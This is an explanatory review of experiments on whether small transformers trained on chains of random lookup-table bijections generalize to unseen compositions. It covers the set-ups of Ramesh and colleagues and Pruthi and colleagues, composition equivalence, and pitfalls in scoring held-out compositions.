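# Generalization to unseen compositions of learned bijections in small autoregressive transformers

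## The question and the basic experiment

Compositional generalization is the ability to combine familiar operations in ways not seen in training. For example, someone who can sort a list and can remove duplicates from a list can also do one after the other without being taught the combination. It is hard to use large language models to test whether neural networks learn this ability from examples because, as Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, researchers mostly do not know what the training data contained. A model may answer an unusual request correctly by composing operations, or because the same request appeared in its training data.

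For that reason, some researchers study the question on a small scale. They train a very small transformer (the type of neural network behind current language models) from random starting weights on some chains of a few simple functions, then test it on chains they held out. Because they create all the training data themselves, they can be certain that a chain is new. *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) set up the experiment in the form that later work has adopted. Three years later, Pruthi and colleagues still use random one-to-one functions on strings of six symbols, and the same model code. An earlier version of the 2023 paper was titled *How Capable Can a Transformer Become?*. The International Conference on Machine Learning published the final version in 2024, which links to public code.

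As the earlier paper's title suggests, the motive is to learn how much a model can do. If a model can compose its skills, the number of tasks it can do grows far faster than the number in its training data, and testing the skills separately will greatly underestimate it. If it cannot, testing them separately captures nearly everything it can do. Pruthi and colleagues add that predicting a new program's output, planning an unfamiliar sequence of actions and building a proof from known steps all require using old operations in new orders.

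### Bijections and their composition

A bijection here is a function from a set of symbols to itself that sends no two symbols to the same one. On a small set, it can be written as a lookup table. For example, f could send the symbols 0, 1, 2 and 3 to 2, 0, 3 and 1 respectively, and g could send them to 1, 0, 3 and 2. Applying a bijection to a string replaces each symbol with its entry in the table, regardless of the symbol's neighbours. Under f, the string "0 1 3" becomes "2 0 1".

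Composition means applying functions one after another, and with bijections the order usually matters. For example, f turns "0 1 3" into "2 0 1", and g turns that into "3 1 0". If g is applied first, it turns "0 1 3" into "1 0 2", and f turns that into "0 2 3".

| Symbol | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| g | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| f, then g | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| g, then f | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

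Both compositions are themselves lookup tables, and no one could tell from the entries 3, 1, 2, 0 alone that they came from f and g. A network trained on "f, then g" could store that row as one more table, apply it correctly to every string, and still fail on "g, then f". Memorizing compositions means answering correctly on trained compositions, even for new strings, but failing on compositions left out of training.

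The identity is the bijection that leaves its input unchanged. Experimenters use it as filler, so that a list with room for five functions can also express a composition of two.

*Memorize or generalize?* (Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni, 2018) introduced lookup tables for this purpose because learning them requires only rote memorization. If a network learns each table but fails on a chain of them, difficulty in learning the individual tables cannot explain the failure. The output of any bijection is also a valid input for any other, so chains can have any length, and each chain is itself a bijection. The experimenter can compute the correct output for every chain and input.

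Bijections lose no information, because different inputs stay different at every step and any step can be undone. Changing one function in a list, while leaving the rest alone, therefore always changes the overall function. (If the lists "a, h, b" and "a, k, b" gave the same results, undoing a and b on both sides would show that h and k are the same table.) So a model that ignores a slot will get some inputs wrong. Pruthi and colleagues also tried several other functions, including one that deletes everything except the vowels. Later steps then have less to act on, so two different lists are much more likely to give equal outputs (composition equivalence), and a right answer on an unseen list is weaker evidence that the model has generalized. Pruthi and colleagues use random bijections as the clean control case, although few real skills look like a random table.

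### What an autoregressive transformer is

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which here contains the data symbols and the names of the functions. The network turns each token into a vector, a column of numbers whose length is the model's width. It also adds information about the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer changes them in two stages.

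Attention moves information between positions. At every position, the network computes weights for that position and all earlier ones, forms a weighted average of the information stored there, and adds it to that position's vector. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then processes each vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result back to the vector. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at each position into a probability for each token in the vocabulary to come next. In autoregressive use, the program picks a next token from those probabilities, appends it to the sequence, and runs the network again on the longer sequence.

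Training adjusts the weights so that the actual next token gets a high probability. For a sequence of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and weights $w$, Ramesh and colleagues minimize

$$L(w) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \log p_w(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t),$$

which is small when the model gives each token a high probability in view of the tokens before it. The sum covers the question as well as the answer. But the data symbols in the question are random, and no model can predict them better than chance, so most of what there is to learn lies in the results that follow.

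Ramesh and colleagues construct explicit weights for a one-layer transformer that composes functions correctly, provided it can write out every intermediate result. Its attention stage retrieves the name of the next function and combines it with the current symbol. Its MLP acts as the lookup table, with one hidden unit for each pair of function and symbol. This construction proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them.

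### The set-up of Ramesh and colleagues

Ramesh and colleagues use ten data symbols and strings of six, each symbol drawn at random, which makes a million possible strings. A composition is a list with five slots. In the main version of the experiment each slot has four bijections of its own, and any slot may hold the identity instead. (The study has a second family of functions, which rearrange the six positions and leave the symbols alone. They come up in some experiments with shorter lists.)

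A prompt consists of task tokens, which name the functions in order, followed by data tokens, the symbols to which the functions apply. After the prompt, training sequences in the direct format give only the final result, while those in the step-by-step format give the result of every function in turn, including identities. The example below shows the same prompt in both formats, using the toy functions from above, with f in the second slot, g in the fourth and the identity ("id") elsewhere. The gaps are only for readability.

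```
direct:        id f id g id   0 1 3   3 1 0
step-by-step:  id f id g id   0 1 3   0 1 3   2 0 1   2 0 1   3 1 0   3 1 0
```

In the real experiment, with strings of six symbols, a direct sequence has 17 tokens by this layout and a step-by-step sequence has 41. The difference in length matters less than how much the network must compute at once. To produce a symbol in the step-by-step format, the network applies one table, using the symbol six places earlier and one task token. Each result then becomes part of the input for the next step. In the direct format, the network can hold intermediate results only inside its layers, and it must apply all five tables before it produces the first output symbol.

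Theorists have studied the same contrast. *Indexing* (2026), a paper on what small transformers can compute in principle, describes function composition as the most-studied primitive in its field. It lists a 2025 result that one-layer transformers of any size need exactly k written-out steps to compose k functions, under a simplified form of attention in which each position draws on a single other position. This result may not carry over to the experiment with bijections, because the function is typically part of the input in that literature, whereas the network in the experiment must store the tables in its weights.

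Each training run uses 100,000 sequences in one of the two formats. If they come from 100 different compositions, there are about 1,000 strings per composition, a thousandth of all possible strings. That is more than enough to determine the composition, because its table has only ten entries and each string shows six symbols and their results. On average, about five random strings are enough to reveal the whole table. The hard part of the test is therefore handling new compositions, not new strings.

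Ramesh and colleagues build their model with nanoGPT, Andrej Karpathy's code for training GPT-style transformers, which is about 600 lines of Python (Willison, 2023). The model has 12 layers, a width of 120, and 12 attention heads that run in parallel in each layer. The MLPs have 480 hidden units. By the usual count, the model has about two million weights. Training makes 100 passes through the data in batches of 512 sequences, or roughly 19,500 updates. The optimizer is AdamW, a standard variant of gradient descent, with a learning rate that falls from 0.0003 to 0.00006 and a weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) of 0.001. After training, Ramesh and colleagues test the model on 1,000 strings for each composition.

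The experiment does not require these exact numbers. Pruthi and colleagues keep the 100,000 sequences and the strings of six but use 26 letters, six functions and a model with three layers and six heads. They report similar trends for a larger model with 12 layers and 12 heads.

### Counting the compositions

Five slots with four functions each make 20 functions, and the identity brings the total to 21. In an in-order composition, every function appears in the slot where training allows it. Each slot then has five options, its four functions or the identity, so there are $5^5 = 3{,}125$ in-order compositions.

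These 3,125 compositions vary widely in length. The table below groups them by the number of slots that hold a function other than the identity. It also gives the counts for a second version of the experiment, in which the same four functions are available in every slot.

| Functions other than the identity | In-order lists | Distinct functions if all slots offer the same four |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
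| 1 | 20 | 4 |
| 2 | 160 | 16 |
| 3 | 640 | 64 |
| 4 | 1,280 | 256 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Total | 3,125 | 1,365 |

The total of 1,365 is lower because identities can move about without any effect. If f and g are available everywhere, then "id f id g id" and "f g id id id" name the same function, and so do eight other lists. What counts is only the sequence that remains after one crosses out the identities, and with four functions there are 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 such sequences. Where each slot has its own functions this cannot happen, since a function's name already fixes its place. (Two quite different lists might still produce the same table by accident. There are 10! = 3,628,800 bijections on ten symbols, so among 3,125 compositions a coincidence or two would be no surprise.)

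Lists with three or more real functions make up 94 percent of the 3,125 compositions, so any average over the full set mostly reflects performance on those lists. A model that handles single functions and pairs perfectly but fails on anything longer gets only 181 compositions right.

If any function may go into any slot, each slot has 21 options and there are $21^5 = 4{,}084{,}101$ possible lists. Ramesh and colleagues give this as the number of out-of-order compositions, those in which some function is out of its usual slot, but it also includes the 3,125 in-order lists. The number of different functions must be smaller, because only 3,628,800 bijections exist. Lists that differ only in where the identity appears compute the same function, so there are at most 3,368,421 different functions, and chance coincidences between other lists must reduce the number a good deal further. The "nearly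 4 million" functions to which their models partly generalize are therefore lists, some of which compute the same function. That is still an enormous number next to a few dozen trained compositions, but the count of lists and the count of functions need separate names.

### Earlier tests with lookup tables

Liška and colleagues used LSTMs, networks that read a sequence one symbol at a time and keep a memory as they go. They drew eight random tables over the eight three-bit strings and formed all 64 ordered pairs of tables. They trained 50,000 networks from different starting weights, first on the single tables and then on tables and pairs together, and withheld two of the eight inputs from every pair. About 2 percent of the networks were correct on more than 80 percent of the withheld items, and 0.75 percent were correct on more than 90 percent.

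Every pair of functions occurred in training, and the test used new inputs. This was still a fair test of composition, because a network that had only memorized the composed table would have no entry for a withheld input. With strings of six symbols, withholding inputs is no longer enough, because training soon fills in every entry, so the experimenter has to withhold whole compositions. (Ramesh and colleagues contrast their thousands of functions with "128 capabilities" in earlier work. That figure seems to be the number of test items used by Liška and colleagues, two for each pair. The number of functions was 72.) The 2018 networks also wrote out the intermediate result before the final one, though Liška and colleagues found much the same without this step.

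In *Learning compositionally through attentive guidance*, Hupkes, Singh and colleagues (2018) reused the eight tables and 64 pairs but made the test stricter by showing some tables in training only on their own, never in a pair.

*The Neural Data Router* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) tested transformers on the task a little later, training them on chains of one to five tables and testing them on chains of nine or ten. A plain transformer got 12 to 13 percent right, no better than guessing among eight symbols. Only a modified architecture reached 100 percent. It uses the same weights in every layer, so that each table is available at each step, and it can hold a symbol unchanged until it is needed.

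*CTL++* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2022) tested new combinations of functions rather than longer chains. It split the functions into two groups. In one variant, successive functions in training always came from different groups, while the test chained functions from the same group. Training also included each function on its own, so only the combinations were new in the test, yet the transformer averaged only 21 percent accuracy. In the reverse variant, with same-group chains in training and alternating chains in the test, it averaged 75 percent, but results varied widely between runs, and one in five exceeded 95 percent. The modified architecture that had solved the longer chains did hardly better here. Bidirectional LSTMs, which read the sequence in both directions, passed both variants (95 and 100 percent), so the task was solvable.

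These transformers had to output the final symbol directly, without writing intermediate results. Ramesh and colleagues let the model write these results. They also raised the number of compositions from dozens to thousands, which lets an experimenter vary what fraction of the compositions the training data covers.

### Three questions

The main question is how many of the 3,125 possible compositions training must include before the model gets the rest right. In the step-by-step format, a lower limit is four, since four well-chosen lists of five functions would show each of the 20 functions once. A model that learned only whole compositions would need all 3,125. Only experiments can show where a real transformer falls between those figures.

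A related question is whether a model must train on compositions to learn to chain functions. In a base training set, at most one slot holds a function other than the identity, so the model sees each function only in isolation. A random training set instead contains compositions drawn at random from all those allowed. Comparing the two sets separates learning the functions from learning to chain them.

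The remaining question is when a model memorizes whole compositions instead of learning the individual bijections. Learning the bijections takes 20 tables of ten entries, 200 entries in all, plus a general procedure for applying them in order. Storing each composition as a separate table takes 1,000 entries for 100 trained compositions and 31,250 for the whole set. A network with two million weights appears to have ample room for either solution, and both give perfect answers on every trained composition, so the training loss does not favour the smaller one. Which solution the model learns therefore depends on the data, the format and how the weights happen to change during training.

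## Choosing held-out compositions that are new, and scoring them

A held-out composition is a list of functions that never occurred in training, but it may compute the same function as a list that did. Suppose training includes "f g id id id", the experimenter holds out "id f id g id", and f and g may go into any slot. Both lists map any given string to the same result. A direct-format model could store one table for "f, then g", learn that identity tokens make no difference, and answer the held-out prompt perfectly. It would have generalized modestly without composing f and g.

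Pruthi and colleagues argue that many reported successes of direct-format models are of this kind. Most benchmarks call a composition unseen if its list of functions is missing from the training data. Pruthi and colleagues propose a stricter test, under which a composition is new only if no list used in training maps the same inputs to the same outputs.

### Composition equivalence

Two compositions F and F′ are equivalent on a set of inputs S if F(x) = F′(x) for every x in S. The set may contain all inputs or only some of them. For a given split into training and test compositions, Pruthi and colleagues measure the share of the test that is not really new:

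$$\delta_{\text{equiv}} = \frac{\text{test compositions with an equivalent in training}}{\text{all test compositions}}$$

At 0, every test composition computes a function that training never showed. At 1, none does.

The identity is the simplest source of equivalents. If any function may go into any slot, a sequence of k non-identity functions fits into L slots in $\binom{L}{k}$ ways, with the identity filling the rest. Other equivalents depend on what the functions do. Extracting the vowels from a string and then sorting them gives the same result as sorting the string and then extracting its vowels. Similarly, a recursive and an iterative program for the Fibonacci numbers are equivalent although their steps differ.

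*The Coverage Principle* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar term, "functionally equivalent fragments", for pieces of an input that a model can exchange because they led to the same results in training. It uses these fragments to explain generalization when the task is fixed and the data vary. Composition equivalence instead compares whole lists of functions, so it concerns changes of task.

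### Two data sets, with and without equivalents

Pruthi and colleagues used six random bijections on the 26 letters as a control. No letter maps to itself, and each input consists of six different letters. Every composition uses each of its functions once, so six functions give 6! = 720 possible orders. They compared the outputs of every pair of compositions on 1,000 random strings and found no duplicates.

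Adding an identity to the six bijections gives seven slots and 7! = 5,040 lists, but still only 720 orders of the original six, each of which appears in seven lists. (The paper's text gives 620 groups, apparently an error, since its own split into 576 and 144 groups adds up to 720.) In a random split with 80 percent of the lists in training, a test list is functionally new only if all six of its equivalents are also in the test set. The chance of that is 0.2⁶, or about 1 in 16,000. With roughly a thousand test lists, the test set will most likely contain no new function, even though none of its lists appear in training.

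Direct-format models reach near-perfect accuracy on random splits of this kind, but without the identity they score zero on held-out orders of the same bijections. Pruthi and colleagues also found that a model must be trained on about four or five of the seven lists in a group before it answers the others correctly. A random 80/20 split puts an average of 4.8 lists from each test list's group in the training set, which is about as many as the model needs.

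Their other data set consists of six operations on strings. Two of the operations need a second string, so every prompt contains two.

| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| sort | the letters in alphabetical order |
| shift | each letter replaced by the next one, and z by a |
| filter | the vowels only, in their original order |
| mode | the most frequent letter, or the alphabetically first in a tie |
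| concatenate | the first string followed by the second |
| union | the different letters of both strings, in order of first appearance |

Some compositions of these operations are exactly equivalent, such as "sort, mode" and "mode, sort", and many others give the same output only on some inputs. Concatenate and union, for example, give the same output when the two strings share no letters, which happens about 17 percent of the time for two random strings of six different letters. Filter returns an empty string for about 24 percent of such strings, and sorting or shifting an empty string has no effect. A model can therefore give the correct output on many inputs without applying the functions in the prompt.

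### Grouping equivalent lists and building splits

For bijections, an experimenter can compare lookup tables. For the string operations, Pruthi and colleagues estimate how often two compositions agree on N = 1,000 random inputs:

$$CE(F,F') = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}\left[F(x_s)=F'(x_s)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they do not. Two compositions are linked if their score exceeds 0.01, and linked compositions belong to the same group. If F is linked to G and G to H, all three are in one group, even if F and H never agree. This makes the groups large, so the 720 orders of the six operations fall into just 14 groups. Agreement within a group ranges from 1 percent of inputs to all of them.

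To build a split without shared equivalents, they put each group entirely in training or entirely in the test. To increase sharing, they swap about half the members of a test group for members of a training group, which keeps the test set the same size. The low threshold makes "no shared equivalents" a strict condition. "All shared" is looser, because a test composition may only weakly resemble anything in training.

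### How accuracy rises with shared equivalents

With 1,000 strings for the estimate, direct-format models answered 0.4 percent of test prompts correctly when no group was shared and 78 percent when all were. The rise between these points is far from even:

| Test compositions with shared equivalents | 0% | 20% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the test | 0.4% | 6.2% | 10.0% | 22.0% | 44.9% | 78.2% |

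If the model could answer every test composition that has an equivalent in training, accuracy at 50 percent sharing would be about 50 percent, not 10, so having an equivalent in training does not guarantee success. Pruthi and colleagues give two reasons why accuracy stays below 100 percent even with full sharing: some compositions agree on only part of the inputs, and some groups have only four to six members, too few to learn from. The trend appears with as few as 10 strings and as many as 10,000.

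The threshold matters much more. The next table shows the accuracy of direct-format models at each threshold. Two compositions count as equivalent if they agree on more than the stated share of inputs.

| Threshold | Accuracy, no equivalents shared | Accuracy, all shared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 73% |
| 0.50 | 28% | 84% |
| 0.75 | 68% | 88% |
| 0.95 | 84% | 91% |

At a threshold of 0.95, two compositions that agree on 90 percent of inputs count as unrelated, so one can be in training and the other in the test. An experimenter who removed only near-exact duplicates would report 84 percent accuracy on "new" compositions. Under the strictest condition, which also removes weaker matches, the same kind of model gets almost nothing right. Different parts of the paper give figures between 0.4 and 4 percent for this condition, but the pattern is the same.

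Part of that fall may come from poor training coverage, which can hurt a model even where equivalence plays no part. One of the groups contains 24 lists, all ending in union and concatenate. There are 4! = 24 ways to order the other four operations, so this group seems to include every list with that ending, and moving it to the test set removes the ending from training. The string operations alone cannot separate the effects of coverage and equivalence. The bijections provide better evidence, because the models still fail on them even though holding out random orders removes no ending from training.

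When the bijections include the identity, the kind of position information also matters. When Pruthi and colleagues gave the model a separate learned vector for each absolute position, accuracy stopped rising once about half the groups were shared. Most of the remaining errors were on lists that begin with the identity. So a model may get even an exactly equivalent composition wrong if the identity appears in an unfamiliar position.

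### Checks on pretrained models

Pruthi and colleagues repeated the test with Gemma 3 1B, a pretrained language model from Google with about a billion weights. After they fine-tuned it on the string operations, it too did well on groups shared with training and poorly when none were shared. A larger model pretrained on language and code can thus learn the same shortcut, at least on this artificial task.

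They also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict the outputs of programs from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark built from programming-contest problems. Different people's solutions to one problem compute the same function in different ways, so they serve as natural equivalents. The experiment used nine problems with six solutions each. They varied how many problems (none, five or all nine) had four of their six solutions in the fine-tuning data, and kept the total amount of data the same. Accuracy on the remaining solutions rose substantially for problems with solutions in the fine-tuning data, but barely for the others. Replacing function names with random strings made no difference, so the model was not just linking a name to an answer.

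This is much weaker evidence than the small-scale experiments provide. There are only nine problems, and the experimenters could not control how the solutions differed in length, structure and libraries. A few functions improved even without a related function in the fine-tuning data. Llama may also have already been trained to predict program outputs, though Pruthi and colleagues assume it had not, based on its performance before fine-tuning. They do not claim that equivalence is the only reason for the gains.

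### Averages that include the trained compositions

Even a perfect split is of little use if the reported score mixes trained and held-out compositions. Suppose a model has memorized m of M compositions and merely guesses on the rest, with a chance c of getting each symbol right. Its average accuracy over all M is

$$A = \frac{m}{M} + \left(1-\frac{m}{M}\right)c.$$

A model that has memorized 2,000 of 3,125 compositions therefore scores at least 64 percent on the full set, even if it gets all the others wrong. If it has memorized 500 of 625, it scores at least 80 percent.

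Ramesh and colleagues report their direct-format results as averages of this kind. With ten symbols, c is 10 percent. The table compares their results with a pure memorizer's. It also gives the accuracy on held-out compositions that each average implies, assuming the model answers every trained composition perfectly.

| Trained compositions | Reported average | Pure memorizer | Implied held-out accuracy |
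|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 3,125 | 9% | 13% | 6% |
| 500 of 3,125 | 21% | 24% | 6% |
| 1,000 of 3,125 | 38% | 39% | 9% |
| 2,000 of 3,125 | 66% | 68% | 6% |
| 100 of 625 | 21% | 24% | 6% |
| 250 of 625 | 44% | 46% | 7% |
| 500 of 625 | 88% | 82% | 40% |

The first four rows come from compositions of five functions, and the last three from pairs of bijections with 25 choices for each. Guessing explains the reported averages, even though their steady rise from 9 to 66 percent could be mistaken for a model gradually learning to compose. The implied accuracy on held-out compositions stays at or below chance throughout. Where it falls below 10 percent, imperfect answers on trained compositions may be part of the reason. Ramesh and colleagues describe these runs as failures to generalize.

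The last row differs because an average of 88 percent requires about 40 percent accuracy on the 125 held-out pairs, and more if the model made any mistakes on the trained ones. Ramesh and colleagues count this run as a failure too, and it is far from success. But 40 percent is four times the chance level, so the model learned something that carries over to new pairs.

Averaging hardly affects the step-by-step results, because the 100 trained compositions make up only 3.2 percent of the total. A model that only memorized those compositions would score about 13 percent, and a model can average 100 percent only if it gets nearly all the held-out compositions right.

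### Per-token accuracy and exact match

Ramesh and colleagues score each of the last six tokens separately and average the scores. Pruthi and colleagues give 1 for a completely correct output and 0 for anything else, so results under the two rules are not directly comparable.

Chance accuracy is much higher under per-token scoring than under exact match. Two random tables on ten symbols agree on one entry on average, so a model that applies the wrong table still gets about 10 percent of tokens right. Under exact match, random guessing gets a string of six symbols right once in a million tries. A model that fails completely can therefore score 10 percent per token and zero under exact match.

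Above the floor, the relation between the two scores depends on how the errors are spread. The 40 percent implied for the held-out pairs could arise in different ways. If the model has a third of the pairs entirely right and guesses on the rest, exact match is about 33 percent. If it has four of the ten table entries right for every pair, a random string is fully correct with probability 0.4⁶, so exact match is about 0.4 percent. Reporting scores for each composition would distinguish these cases, which the average does not.

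Exact match measures whether the model has learned the whole function, but it misses partial learning, which per-token accuracy shows. Both are easy to compute, so there is little reason to report only one.

### Free and guided generation

In the step-by-step format, the model must also write every intermediate result, and the experimenter has to decide how to handle mistakes. The model can continue from its own output, including any mistakes (free generation), or predict each token from the correct earlier tokens, which the program supplies (guided generation).

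Guided and free generation can give very different scores. If the model applies each function correctly to 80 percent of symbols, it scores 80 percent in guided generation. In free generation, each symbol goes through five steps, and the probability that all five are right is 0.8⁵, about 33 percent. Because the functions are bijections, a single mistake always changes the final symbol, and only a second mistake can correct it.

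Guided accuracy on the last six tokens therefore measures whether the model can apply the function in the last slot to a correct result from the slot before, not whether it can compose functions. Ramesh and colleagues found the same general trends across several scoring methods, except that when training contained only compositions of two functions, guided accuracy was high but free accuracy was not.

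Guidance can also inflate scores in the direct format. Ramesh and colleagues draw symbols with replacement, so about 22 percent of positions in a string of six repeat an earlier symbol. If the program supplies the correct earlier outputs, a model can copy the answer for a repeated symbol without knowing the table. A model that copied at those positions and guessed elsewhere would score about 30 percent per token. Free generation removes this advantage, and so does using strings with no repeated symbols.

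Pruthi and colleagues found that step-by-step models working on string operations sometimes wrote wrong intermediate results and still ended with the right answer. When the functions were bijections and did not include the identity, accuracy was exactly the same for the final output as for the full sequence of steps. The score should therefore cover every step when the functions lose information.

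### Identity padding in the 2023 experiment

Pruthi and colleagues offer two explanations for why direct-format models in the earlier study scored well above zero on bijections. The first is that scores were averaged over trained and held-out compositions. The second is that filling unused slots with the identity made some test compositions equivalent to training ones. They call the second explanation likely but do not rerun the earlier experiment to test it.

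The table of reported averages shows that the averaging alone accounts for the results on five functions. The padding can hardly have contributed, because Ramesh and colleagues gave each slot its own four functions in that experiment, so shifting the identities never yields another in-order list. That leaves only the one or two chance coincidences expected among the 3,125 lists, which are far too few to affect an average.

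The objection does apply to the version in which all slots offer the same four functions, because its 3,125 lists compute only 1,365 different functions. If training covered 2,000 random lists, about two thirds of the held-out lists would have an equivalent in training. But Ramesh and colleagues' results for this version use the step-by-step format and far fewer training lists. With 50 training lists, only about 6 percent of the others have an equivalent in training, yet the model's accuracy over all lists is 100 percent, so equivalents explain very little of that success.

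Neither explanation accounts for the run on pairs of bijections that reached 88 percent. That run did not pad the pairs to a longer list, and averaging explains at most 82 percent. Pruthi and colleagues report zero exact matches on held-out pairs, but they trained on only 24 of 30 pairs, compared with 500 of 625 in the earlier study. The different scoring may also explain some of the gap, since a model that gets four of ten entries right in every table would score zero under exact match.

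### Making and checking a split

1. List all the allowed compositions and work out what each one computes. For bijections, apply the composition to every symbol once and write down the resulting table. For other functions, run all compositions on the same 1,000 or more random inputs.
2. Group the compositions that have the same table. Where functions lose information, also group those that agree on a small share of inputs, such as 1 percent, and repeat the analysis with other thresholds.
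3. Assign whole groups at random to training or test. Then check that training still shows every function in each slot and beside each neighbour that the test requires. If it does not, redraw the split or report the gap.
4. Before training, calculate the chance level and the score of a pure memorizer for every average that the study will report.
5. After training, test the model on trained compositions with new strings. If it fails there, its failure on held-out compositions is no evidence about composition.
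6. Score the held-out compositions separately, using free generation. Report per-token accuracy and exact match for each composition, and in the step-by-step format check the intermediate results too. Repeat the whole procedure with several splits and several sets of starting weights.

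## Training on base functions alone or on random compositions

A function is active if it is not the identity. The base training set of Ramesh and colleagues contains 21 lists. One has five identities, and each of the other 20 has a different active function in its own slot and identities in the other four. A random training set contains k lists drawn uniformly at random from the 3,125 in-order compositions. All the results on bijections below use the step-by-step format.

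The two kinds of set have almost nothing in common:

| Active functions | Base set | 50 random compositions, on average | All in-order compositions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.3 | 20 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.6 | 160 |
| 3 | 0 | 10.2 | 640 |
| 4 | 0 | 20.5 | 1,280 |
| 5 | 0 | 16.4 | 1,024 |

If the 100,000 training sequences are spread evenly over the base set, each function appears in about 4,800 of them, far more than the model needs to learn its table. With fifty random compositions, each function appears in about 20,000 sequences, but base training is unlikely to be limited by a shortage of examples. The base set does, however, lack any example of one active function following another.

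### How the two training sets compare

The model that Ramesh and colleagues trained on only the base functions does not generalize to the full set of 3,125 compositions, while models trained on a few dozen random compositions get nearly all 3,125 right.

Grouping the results by the number of active functions shows that each model is weak on the kind of composition its training set lacks. The base-trained model does poorly on compositions of four or five functions, while the model trained on 50 random compositions does poorly on those of only a few.

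An average over all 3,125 lists barely shows the second weakness, because few of the lists are short. A model that guessed on every list with at most two active functions and was perfect on the rest would still average about 95 percent. The average does show the weakness of base training, because 74 percent of the lists have four or five active functions.

It is odd that the random-trained model finds short compositions hard at all. In a random set, each slot holds the identity about as often as it holds any one of its four functions. A model that handled every slot separately would have had equal practice with all five options, and should do as well on "id f id id id" as on a list of five active functions. If it does worse, its treatment of one slot probably still depends on what the other slots contain. (With only 50 lists, chance also plays a part, since each option appears in its slot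 only about ten times.)

For each of the 20 functions, Ramesh and colleagues also averaged accuracy over all the compositions that use it. The models seemed to have learned all the functions about equally well, so a few badly learned ones do not explain the results.

Training on random compositions does not guarantee generalization either. Ramesh and colleagues trained LSTMs on 50 random compositions, and several reached more than 99 percent accuracy on those, but none exceeded 29 percent on held-out compositions. An LSTM can therefore memorize the same data from which a transformer learns to compose.

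### Adding ten compositions to the base set

Ramesh and colleagues then added ten in-order compositions to the base set, for a total of 31, and the model generalized to nearly all 3,125 in-order compositions. They tested it on every one with up to three active functions, and on a sample of 1,000 each from those with four and those with five.

Ten compositions cover only some of the possible pairs of adjacent functions. The five slots have four adjacent positions, each with 16 possible pairs of active functions, for a total of 64. Each composition contains four of these pairs, so ten compositions contain at most 40. The model was therefore tested on at least 24 pairs it had never seen.

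Some functions may not appear in any of the ten compositions. If the ten were drawn at random, any given function is missing from all of them with probability (4/5)¹⁰, about 11 percent, so on average about two of the 20 functions appear only in the base compositions. If two functions from different slots were missing, and the model failed on every composition containing either of them, it would fail on 36 percent of the full set, which does not fit with near-complete generalization. More likely, the model learned these two functions' tables from the base compositions, learned how to chain functions from compositions that contained other functions, and could then chain these two as well.

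This makes the failure of training on the base set alone more informative, since the model has the capacity to compose all 20 functions and the base set contains all 20 tables. With a very small amount of additional data, the model succeeds.

### Why knowing every function is not enough

To compose in the step-by-step format, a model must apply the function in the current slot to the string it wrote last. Training on the base set rewards this rule, but it rewards several other rules just as much. Take the toy functions f and g from the start, with f in the second slot and g in the fourth, and the string "0 1 3":

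| Rule | Results for "id f id id id" | Results for "id f id g id" |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the current slot's function to the latest string | 013, 201, 201, 201, 201 | 013, 201, 201, 310, 310 |
| Apply the most recent active function to the original string | 013, 201, 201, 201, 201 | 013, 201, 201, 102, 102 |
| Apply the first active function, then only copy | 013, 201, 201, 201, 201 | 013, 201, 201, 201, 201 |

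The three rules give the same output on every base composition, so they have the same training loss. Their outputs differ once a list contains two active functions, and only the top rule is correct there.

The model might also select the wrong task token. A base prompt has at most one active function, so attention could find it by selecting whichever task token is not an identity, regardless of the current slot. Ramesh and colleagues mention five identity tokens, apparently one for each slot. In the models they examined, the vectors for the task tokens are orthogonal to one another, except those for the five identities. If the model represents all five alike, the one active token would be easy to pick out. With two active functions, this kind of attention would have no basis for choosing between them.

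These are hypotheses. Ramesh and colleagues show that base training fails but don't identify the rule the model learns instead, and their published attention maps come from a model trained on 50 random compositions. Their results count against the two wrong rules in the table, at least in pure form. Under either rule, accuracy would fall to about 10 percent with two active functions and stay there. A model that does worst on four or five functions and learns shorter compositions before longer ones looks more like one that gets each step right some of the time.

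A direct test would give a base-trained model prompts with two active functions and compare its wrong answers with each rule's output. A few hundred prompts should be enough, because the rules give different outputs on most strings.

Pruthi and colleagues describe the gap in terms of the data. They compare how often each pair of functions (a, b) occurs side by side in the test and in training:

$$D_{\text{pair}} = \sum_{a,b} P_{\text{test}}(a,b)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{test}}(a,b)}{P_{\text{train}}(a,b)}$$

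The measure is 0 when each pair is equally common in training and test, and infinite when the test contains a pair that training lacks. In the experiments with bijections, accuracy held up well as the frequencies of pairs shifted, and dropped only when pairs were missing from training. The base set is such a case, because 64 percent of neighbouring pairs in the full set of compositions consist of two active functions, and the base set contains none of these.

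Yet the measure is also infinite for the base set with ten added compositions, and the model trained on that set succeeds. The set still lacks at least 24 of the 64 pairs, and about 43 if the ten are random draws. So a model can succeed without seeing every pair in training, and the number of missing pairs is more informative here than whether any are missing.

### Training with a fixed number of active functions

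Ramesh and colleagues also varied the number of active functions in the training compositions from two to five. They report that the model generalizes to most in-order compositions only if training includes compositions of at least three functions.

The description of these training sets is not quite consistent. It refers both to limiting the maximum number of functions and to using compositions of exactly two, three, four or five. The difference matters most at five. If every training composition has five active functions, no identity token appears in training, yet 2,101 of the 3,125 test compositions contain one. The model could get those right only if it happened to copy the string whenever it was given an unfamiliar task token. The safer conclusion is that training on pairs of functions was not enough, while training on triples was.

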